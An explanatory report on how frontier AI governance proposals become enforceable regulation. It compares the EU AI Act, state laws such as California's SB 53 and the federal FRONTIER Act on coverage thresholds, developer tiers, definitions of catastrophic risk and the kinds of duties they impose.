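# Turning frontier AI governance proposals into enforceable regulation

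## What a proposal leaves open and a regulation must settle

Frontier AI regulation is the enacted and proposed law that governs companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models, which policymakers call *frontier models*. Statutes usually identify these models by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. The company that trains a model is its *developer* ("provider" in EU law). The laws target rare and very large harms, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical systems, or a model that escapes its developer's control. American statutes group these harms under *catastrophic risk*. The EU's nearest term, *systemic risk*, is broader.

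By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had enacted laws of this kind. The US Congress had drafts and bills but no statute, yet the federal government still intervened. In June 2026, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the advocacy group ARI, the Trump administration in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme and wants written rules in its place. It also concedes that most of the competing proposals are statements of principle, and that "principles alone seldom make for useful legislative text". A regulator can't fine a company for falling short of a principle, as it can for missing a dated duty that plainly applies to the company.

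### Where the three demands come from

Proposals for frontier AI tend to ask for safety research funding, a new oversight body, and mandatory model *evaluations*, which test what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Two papers from 2023 and 2024 set out most of these measures, in more careful language than the slogans that followed.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that regulation needs at least three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that let regulators see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply. Its 24 authors, who came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, expected self-regulation to fall short and described a series of stronger options. A government could encourage voluntary certification, or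 empower a supervisory authority to publicise violations and impose fines. The strongest option was to require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one, since a model can be stolen before its release. The paper reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate.

That paper proposes evaluation as one of several safety standards, alongside outside scrutiny, deployment rules tied to assessed risk, and monitoring after release. It contains no fixed research budget and does not call for a new agency. It leaves open whether a new or an existing body should do the work, and Anderljung, Schuett and Trager list that among the open questions in their summary of the same title, *Frontier AI Regulation*. They also write that their definition of a frontier model is "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes".

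*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* by 25 researchers, makes all three demands. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to give at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, but attaches no legal mechanism to that request. For oversight, it calls for "fast-acting, tech-savvy institutions". For evaluation, it calls for "mandatory and much more rigorous risk assessments with enforceable consequences", with the burden of proof on the developer.

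A risk assessment in this sense covers more than testing. Bengio and colleagues argued that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails at a task in the laboratory may succeed in a slightly different setting. They therefore wanted developers to submit *safety cases*, structured arguments with evidence that a model's risks stay within acceptable limits, and they wanted requirements to tighten automatically as AI reaches capability milestones. They also criticised governments for settling for reports of "voluntary or underspecified model evaluations". The complaint is fair, though they leave governments to define the milestones and the acceptable limits.

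In the summer of 2026 the leading developers made their own proposals. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead without penalty. Federal law would then displace state laws on the same risks (*preemption*). Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published on 10 June, would have developers test for four kinds of risk and engage outside evaluators to review and publicly criticise their risk reports. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body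 modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under government supervision. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass it to enter the US market.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reduced the disagreement to a choice between two regulators. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei favours an aviation-style regulator for AI that could block releases from the day it starts work, while Hassabis favours a body modelled on FINRA. The Anthropic document is less definite. It offers lawmakers a range of ways to block or deter dangerous releases and accepts that they might start with a lighter one.

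None of these documents is legislative text, and OpenAI describes its own as offering principles "rather than prescribing every implementation detail". Khan's (2026) markup for the Institute for Security + Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, goes through the OpenAI blueprint provision by provision to identify what is missing. The provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term "severe risk", which the blueprint does not define. Companies would publish transparency reports, but the blueprint does not specify which fields a report must contain, how often it is due, where to file it, or who decides disputes over redactions. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, found that Hassabis's plan similarly leaves open how to finance the proposed body, whether it has guaranteed access to models, and how to handle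 findings that turn out to be state secrets. Their concern was practical, because Bloomberg had reported within days of Hassabis's essay that the White House was reviewing a proposal that followed the same template.

### The laws and bills

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest law in force. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, describes in detail how providers can comply.

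American law on frontier AI has so far come from the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares state bills with international rules, found that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones, close to what the industry already did, became law.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a *safety framework*, a written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It also requires developers to report *critical safety incidents* to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

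Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed in early July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its main novelty as a yearly audit by an independent third party. In this *compliance audit*, the auditor checks whether the developer did what its framework and the law require, and need not test the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the disclosure and whistleblower duties, and 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit duties. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since no frontier developer is likely to stay out of all three markets.

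At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. A discussion draft invites comment and has no formal standing in Congress. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the draft covers subjects from workforce training to international standards. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that it would also give CAISI a permanent basis in statute. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would displace state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not state laws on their use. The Institute for Law & AI judged it the best federal attempt to date but advised against passing it as written. The institute asked for narrower preemption and somewhat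 stronger federal powers.

Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reported that the frontier provisions then moved into a separate bill. This was the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to two House committees on the same day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, annual compliance audits for large developers, and an additional requirement that the very largest retain a *licensed verifier*. The bill calls this an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government that judges whether the developer has reduced its risks enough. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by *emergency order*, and states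 could no longer impose new duties on the same subjects. Trahan put forward revised proposals on 19 November, so the July wording may well change. The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage, an outline of a bill with no legal effect.

### What each layer of law can bind

A requirement can sit in a statute, a rule made under a statute, a code or guidance document, or a technical standard. The choice determines whom the requirement binds and how quickly it can be changed.

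A legislature passes a statute, which binds everyone within its terms. Only a statute can create a new regulator's powers, authorise fines against private companies or, in the United States, set out how far federal law displaces state law. But a number in a statute stays fixed until the legislature amends it, and computing costs and test methods change faster than legislatures amend statutes.

A *delegated rule* is one that an agency or the European Commission makes under powers granted by a statute. It is as binding as the statute, but only within the limits of that grant. The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on delegated rules. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to make rules on the minimum content of safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which modifications to a model or framework count as significant. The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for coverage by rule.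 Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower them, so if a model below the thresholds proved dangerous, Congress would apparently have to amend the Act.

American agencies must also follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which ordinarily requires them to publish a draft rule, take public comment and give reasons for their decision. Khan criticizes OpenAI's call for "adaptive institutions" for skipping this step. Khan argues that a body that sets binding requirements cannot rewrite them at will, and that consultation gives companies some predictability and makes it harder for them to capture the process. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, federal judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so it is riskier for Congress to leave a key term vague and hope the agency will define it.

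Codes and guidance explain how to comply with a duty, but they cannot create one by themselves. They can still matter a good deal in practice. For example, a provider that follows the EU's Code of Practice can rely on it to show that it meets the AI Act. Refusing to sign the Code is not an offence, but a provider that refuses must show some other way that it complies with the Act.

Technical standards are the most detailed layer and, on their own, the weakest. Standards organisations write them, relying heavily on industry experts, and they are binding only when a statute, rule or contract makes them so. Anderljung and colleagues point to EU product law, which has left technical specifications to standards since the 1980s. The legislation might require a product to be "sufficiently robust", and a standard defines what that means. This approach fails if the standard does not exist. In 2023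 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the field had no comprehensive set of evaluation methods for frontier models, and three years later Nguyen and colleagues still found no settled science of frontier assessment. A statute that requires "rigorous testing to recognised standards" would therefore depend on standards that have not yet been written.

### The drafter's checklist

Whatever the layer, someone has to answer nine questions before a proposal can bind anyone.

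1. Who is covered: which developers, which models, and when does a modified model count as a new one?
2. What is the duty: to perform an act, such as publishing a report, or to achieve a result, such as keeping risk below a set level?
3. What evidence shows that a developer has met it?
4. Who checks that evidence?
5. What powers do the checkers have to obtain information and access?
6. What consequence follows from a failure?
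7. Who pays for the checking?
8. In what order do the duties start, and what happens when someone misses a deadline?
9. How can the rules change as the technology does?

Consider a sentence that most of these proposals could endorse: "frontier models should be independently tested before release".

The proposals define "frontier models" differently. Anthropic would combine training compute with revenue or research spending. Hassabis would use benchmark scores, which the standards body would set and update. A cheaply trained but very capable model could therefore be exempt under Anthropic's scheme and covered under Hassabis's. Developers also release many versions of each model. OpenAI wants the law to specify when a new version needs a fresh evaluation, but it doesn't suggest a criterion.

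A requirement that a model be "tested" could refer to its dangerous capabilities, the strength of its safeguards, or the overall risk of the system that customers will use. OpenAI's blueprint includes all three. Whether the model must pass the test or only undergo it matters more. The quality of the evidence also depends on the tester's access. Bengio and colleagues wanted outside auditors to have access to a model's internals, and permission to retrain it, from the start of development. Anthropic would give evaluators its most capable models, an unredacted risk report and reasonable answers to their questions. A tester with only the public product could meet the same requirement with a much weaker examination.

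To define "independently", a drafter has to decide who may evaluate and, in practice, who pays them. The evaluator could be a government agency, an industry-funded body, or a private firm hired by the developer. Anthropic's definition excludes evaluators with a financial interest in the developer, but the developer would still hire the evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may shop around for a lenient one, and suggests remedies that include pooled funding and random assignment. Nguyen and colleagues compare evaluators paid by the companies to the credit-rating agencies of 2008, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated.

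A regulation that requires testing "before release" must say what counts as release. Anderljung and colleagues observed that companies use models internally and try them out on paid testers well before the public sees them. If the danger is theft or misuse by an insider, a test just before public release comes late. The law must also set how long the tester has and when the duty takes effect. Anthropic would require outside evaluation within six months of enactment. OpenAI would wait until CAISI has enough staff and expertise, and Khan argues that much of what OpenAI's plan depends on does not exist yet.

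Finally, a regulation has to turn "should be" into "must" and back it with powers and consequences. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers currently grant access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. A statute would have to make access a right and specify what happens after a bad test result. The options Anthropic lists range from fines to a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Lawmakers could let the agency act directly or require it to go to court first. The tests will also need revision, perhaps every quarter at first, by Hassabis's estimate.

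If each of the nine questions had only two possible answers, the sentence would be compatible with 512 (2⁹) different regulations, some with opposite effects. Suppose an evaluation finds that a new model gives substantial help with a biological weapon. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would recommend safeguards, but the developer could release the model anyway if it disclosed the findings and its response and accepted any resulting liability. Under the final stage of Hassabis's plan, a model that failed the assessment could not enter the US market.

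## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Ideally, a frontier AI law would cover every model that could cause a catastrophe and no others. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that by then the developer may already have released the model, or someone may have stolen it. Laws therefore use a proxy that tends to rise with capability and that developers can measure before training. The proxy is usually training compute, though some laws also use the developer's revenue or AI spending.

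The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and applies its strictest rules only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million, according to the Center for Data Innovation. New York's RAISE Act at first had a $100 million floor on the cost of compute, but amendments in March 2026 replaced it with California's wording, which Illinois also uses. The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which CSIS identifies as the model for the later bills. When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had reached that threshold.

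### Counting training compute

A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before starting it. The standard approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic that each parameter needs for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

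For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, this gives

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model is well above the EU threshold and at a little over a third of the American one. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, in which case N counts only the active parameters. If only 40 billion of this model's 400 billion parameters were active, its training compute would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds.

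Developers usually keep training a model after this first stage. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. The FRONTIER Act counts the computation used for this and for fine-tuning (further training on narrower data). If the developer adds 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.06 × 10²⁶ and the model crosses the American threshold, which it would not do if the law counted only the original run.

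*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), lists other parts of the count that are harder to settle. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, and a law could count that computing or ignore it. When a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, some work happens twice. Training might never end if models learn continuously while customers use them.

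These choices can decide whether a law applies. Suppose the reinforcement learning in the example took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, bringing the total to 9.6 × 10²⁵. Counting repeated work equal to 5 percent of that total would lift the model over 10²⁶. The recitals of the EU AI Act, which guide its interpretation, count the compute used to generate synthetic data. The FRONTIER Act mentions neither synthetic data nor repeated work.

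FLOP in these laws means a total number of operations, but both CSIS and Ball and Ramakrishnan define it as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed and can't serve as a limit on a training run. The FRONTIER Act avoids this mistake by referring to a quantity of "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations also prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic.

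### Sorting developers into tiers

Compute brings a company within the FRONTIER Act, and money then determines how much it has to do. The bill text published by Trahan's office sets three tiers:

- A **frontier developer** has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, or started to. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and it must report critical safety incidents.
- A **large frontier developer** also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly compliance audit.
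- A **very large frontier developer** has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending. It must also retain a licensed verifier.

The amounts cover the preceding 36 months and include the developer's affiliates, so the top spending test averages about $3.3 billion a year. Spending counts whether or not the company's accounts treat it as an immediate expense, so a company can't lower its total by deferring the expense.

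A developer must pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who otherwise supports the bill, objects that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and never count as very large. He would make either test sufficient. The table shows how five invented companies would be classified under the bill, under King's amendment and under a third option that uses only a spending test. "Basic" means that only the duties of an ordinary frontier developer apply.

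| Company | Largest model (FLOP) | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Bill as written | Either test | Spending only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | 2 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $40 billion | Very large | Very large | Very large |
| Research lab, almost no revenue | 2 × 10²⁶ | $30 million | $12 billion | Basic | Very large | Very large |
| Research lab, first customers | 2 × 10²⁶ | $60 million | $12 billion | Large | Very large | Very large |
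| Retailer that trained one model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $300 billion | $500 million | Basic | Very large | Basic |
| Rich developer of smaller models | 8 × 10²⁵ | $20 billion | $40 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

King's amendment closes the gap but would also put the retailer in the top tier because of revenue unrelated to AI. A spending test alone works better in these cases, but the last company would still fall outside the bill, however much it spends, because no single model crosses the compute threshold.

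The research lab is a realistic case. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on the earlier discussion draft, cited Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence, which had raised more than $3 billion and had no revenue. Under that draft, it could have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations without telling anyone, because even the basic category had a revenue threshold, as Future of Privacy Forum noted. The FRONTIER Act dropped that threshold, so such a company would now have to report critical safety incidents, but it still wouldn't have to register or write a safety framework.

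Few companies are near the top of this scale. Belfield expected in 2024 that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that the United States had five to ten frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in its markup of OpenAI's blueprint, counted roughly five frontier labs in June 2026. None of these estimates of who is at the frontier came from applying the bill's tests to company accounts, but they are consistent with what Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. He described the bill as aimed at a "handful of companies".

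The EU's lower compute threshold covers more developers. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer several years behind the frontier can cross the threshold. Models are harder to count than firms because many developers no longer publish their training compute. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current. The FRONTIER Act would create a public list of large developers, but no list of the companies in its basic tier.

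### Modified, distilled, internal and open-weight models

Models change after release, and the law has to specify which changes matter. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "substantial modification" to a model requires a new transparency report. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that a "material modification" to a developer's safety framework requires only a public justification.

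The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include a new feature, a new option for customers to fine-tune the model, and the release of the model's weights (its trained parameters), but not retraining. A developer could put a model through months of reinforcement learning, offer the result through the same website, and argue that its deployment hadn't changed. The regulator could answer that the result is a "new" model, but the bill doesn't define "new". The Under Secretary's rules on modifications would have to close this loophole, but it would be safer for Congress to add significant capability gains to the definition.

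It can also be unclear whether a company that modifies someone else's model is covered. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and spends 10²² FLOP fine-tuning it, about a ten-thousandth as much. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with later changes, but doesn't specify whether the original run must be the company's own. The Act could therefore be read as making the start-up a frontier developer, or as covering only the original developer. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models are clearer. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the start-up, that would be about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than it used.

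*Distillation* is a more serious problem for a compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. By the 6ND rule, training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating all those tokens with the 400-billion-parameter model would take another 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Counting synthetic data, as the EU does, raises the student's total more than fivefold, to 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still just under the EU threshold. New York's law originally covered distilled models by name, but the Center for Data Innovation reports that the March 2026 amendments removed them.

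A developer can use its best model to write code or run research without ever releasing it, and the escape or theft of that model would be as dangerous as that of a released one. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so internal use alone never triggers a transparency report. Other provisions of the bill do cover internal use. Large developers must send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Licensed verifiers must assess those risks at very large developers, and an emergency order can stop internal use by any frontier developer. But a research lab with no customers, the kind of company most likely to keep its best model in-house, does not have to send the quarterly summary because it has no revenue. The recitals of the EU AI Act exempt some models that a provider uses purely internally, but not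 models with systemic risk.

An open-weight release, in which the developer lets anyone download the model, is hard to reverse. The FRONTIER Act therefore treats the release of weights as a substantial modification, even if customers have been using the same model online for months. This approach has limits in an emergency. An emergency order covers every modified version of the original weights, as well as later models trained largely on the original's outputs, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. The order does not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights the week before, even though the stranger's copy fits the order's description of the model.

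### Regulating models or companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue first that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, reasoned at length before answering and performed better when it could use more compute to do so. A small version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

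The choice of trigger also affects what a regulation can require. Some failures are the company's rather than a model's, such as not protecting a secret training technique or not noticing that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. Model-by-model rules also deal poorly with dozens of small models that work together. A company-based law could require a developer to report regularly on any dangerous new capability it has found in any of its systems. This duty would not depend on whether a system was a "new model", which would remove much of the uncertainty about modifications in the FRONTIER Act.

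One alternative is to trigger regulation when a model shows a dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this gives developers a reason not to look for one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also address two objections to their proposal. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. They reply that courts and bank regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers the split would be easy to spot. The second is that a cheap model from a small company could become dangerous. They accept this and admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, but maintain that the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

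In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) propose using compute thresholds only to select models for further scrutiny. They concede that better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute an advanced model needs. Some false alarms are tolerable if the next step takes little effort, such as a notification or a short test. Compute also has a practical advantage over spending, since a developer can estimate it for one planned run. A spending threshold would need extra rules, such as how to divide the cost of a data centre that trains models at night and serves customers by day.

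The two triggers suit different duties. A duty to protect secrets or appoint a responsible officer applies to the company, and a spending test identifies the company well. A duty to test a model before release also needs a way to identify the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for hybrid triggers. The FRONTIER Act uses one, but it considers a company's spending only once the company has crossed the compute threshold. If the Act also covered companies based on spending alone, it would cover the last company in the table. The safety framework requirement would need a similar change, because covered developers have to apply the framework only to models above 10²⁶, which would exclude a model like o1-mini.

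### How thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold can become both too strict and too lax. As computing gets cheaper, more companies cross it, including some with ordinary models. Belfield wrote that GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, and that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030. That is 2,000 times the American threshold, so a law meant for a few exceptional models would by then cover many that were far behind the leading ones.

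Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a model as dangerous as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train at enactment would take only 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and a law with a 10²⁶ threshold would no longer cover it. In its comments on a California policy report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI accepts that exact numbers are especially likely to become obsolete. It still defends them because they keep a law narrow and proportionate, and because governments update numerical thresholds in other fields.

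The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, and requires the Under Secretary to review them at least every two years. The bill directs the Under Secretary to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold rather than raise it.

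Neither the bill nor the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains the restriction. The reason is probably political, since lowering the threshold would let an appointed official impose duties, with fines of up to $1 million a day, on companies that Congress never had in mind, whereas raising it releases companies from regulation. The restriction also helps the sponsors keep their promise to leave start-ups alone. However, it means that even an emergency order can reach only a frontier model or something made from one that the order names. If a company trained a dangerous model from scratch with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Secretary would have no power under the Act to stop it.

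King would let the Under Secretary raise or lower the compute threshold. He suggests it would be better still to also cover models that score high on any one of several benchmarks, which the Commerce Department would choose and update. Benchmarks can't identify a covered model before it is trained, and they expose the law to the incentive that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. But adding them to the compute threshold would catch efficient models that the threshold misses. Congress could limit the risk of overreach by requiring published reasons and a notice period before the threshold is lowered, as the bill already does before it is raised.

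The EU chose a more flexible design. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include benchmark results, the amount of training data and the number of business users. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can present evidence that it poses no systemic risk, but must comply unless the Commission accepts that evidence. This design gives the Commission considerable discretion and leaves companies with somewhat less certainty than a fixed threshold would.

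### When a definition misfires

A coverage boundary can also fail because of a clerical error. The FRONTIER Act's text of 22 July 2026 numbers its definitions as paragraphs 1 to 22. Paragraph 11 defines a frontier developer as a company that trained a model with the computing power "set forth in subsection (l)", but the section has no subsection (l). The clause on updating the thresholds also refers to subsections (l), (o) and (v), none of which exists.

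The letters seem to be left over from an earlier version. L is the twelfth letter of the alphabet, and paragraph 12 contains the 10²⁶ threshold. O and V match the paragraphs on large and very large developers in the same way. An American court could correct such an obvious slip, and probably would. But all three tiers depend on the definition of a frontier developer, so a company facing a large fine could begin its defence by arguing that the Act covers nobody. Congress can prevent this by changing a few characters before it votes.

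The definition of "affiliate" contains a worse mistake. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but omits direct control. If a parent company with $20 billion in revenue directly owned a lab that spends $12 billion on AI and earns $30 million, the two would not be affiliates under a literal reading. The parent's revenue wouldn't count, and the lab would stay in the basic tier. If the parent placed a holding company between them, the lab would become a very large frontier developer. This mistake is worse because the definition makes sense as written, which gives a court much less freedom to repair it. California's SB 53 covers control exercised "directly or indirectly", and the same words would fix the federal bill.

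## Defining the risk, the duty and the reportable incident

Some duties are easy to enforce. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. To prove a breach, the state needs the dates of the change and the publication, and an argument that the change was material.

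Few duties about catastrophes can be that simple, because most of them depend on a definition of the catastrophe.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, and it must arise from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

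- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and information that people can already find in much the same form without an AI model.

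Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an incident with 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries qualifies. The harm must come from a single incident. If a model helped 100 unrelated gangs steal $20 million each, the $2 billion total wouldn't qualify, because no single theft would come near the threshold. The damage test covers only property, including intangible property but not a fall in share prices, and the bill doesn't mention lost income. A cyberattack that closed a country's ports for a week could cost billions in trade but damage almost no property, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it counts. The bill also doesn't set a probability at which a risk becomes "material". A developer that put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand would have to guess whether the definition applied, unless the regulator published worked examples.

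California uses the same numbers and almost the same three routes, but its weapons clause requires "expert-level assistance" and omits cyber weapons. If a criminal used a model to write destructive malware and then directed the attack personally, the federal definition could cover it. California's probably would not, because its cyberattack clause applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act has the same definition as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

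The EU defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of a model's reach or its foreseeable effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition has no casualty threshold, no single-incident rule and no list of routes to harm, so the hundred thefts could qualify. The Code of Practice makes this definition easier to apply by naming four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation of people. The American laws have no equivalent of the manipulation risk.

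A broad definition of risk does little damage if it only requires a developer to assess the risk, but it is harder to defend if a regulator can use it to shut down a model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers have this problem. They apply to an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But a catastrophic risk is only the chance of a disaster, so a model with a small but material chance of causing one in ten years arguably presents that risk today. Congress presumably meant that the disaster itself must be close. It could make this clear by requiring a finding that the harm is likely within a stated period unless the government acts.

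### Three kinds of duty

The simplest duty is for a developer to follow its own rules. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. The developer must comply with its framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A violation is easy to prove when the framework is precise. If one developer promises to test every new model for biological risks before release and another promises to test "where appropriate", only the first can clearly break its promise, so the developer with the more precise framework takes on the greater legal risk. A developer that expects to break a promise can also amend the framework first and publish its reasons.

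A regulator can limit this by setting minimum content. The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches, and its effect depends largely on whether the Under Secretary's rules on minimum content prescribe topics or substance. If the rules only require a framework to identify capability thresholds, the developer can still choose a threshold that no model will reach. The rules can prevent this by defining the threshold themselves, for example by requiring the framework to treat a model as dangerous if it enables a novice to complete a list of specified tasks.

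The federal bill's list of topics has no item on applying mitigations. California's list includes "applying mitigations" in response to what the developer's assessments find, but the federal list goes straight from assessing a model to reviewing the results of "such assessment and such mitigation". The omission may be a slip, since the bill's general definition of a framework mentions protocols to mitigate risk, but the Under Secretary would be safer with an express item.

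The most ambitious duty is to reach an outcome, such as the FRONTIER Act's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets this standard if its safeguards are adequate to ensure that its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes this as the benchmark for licensed verifiers when they assess very large developers.

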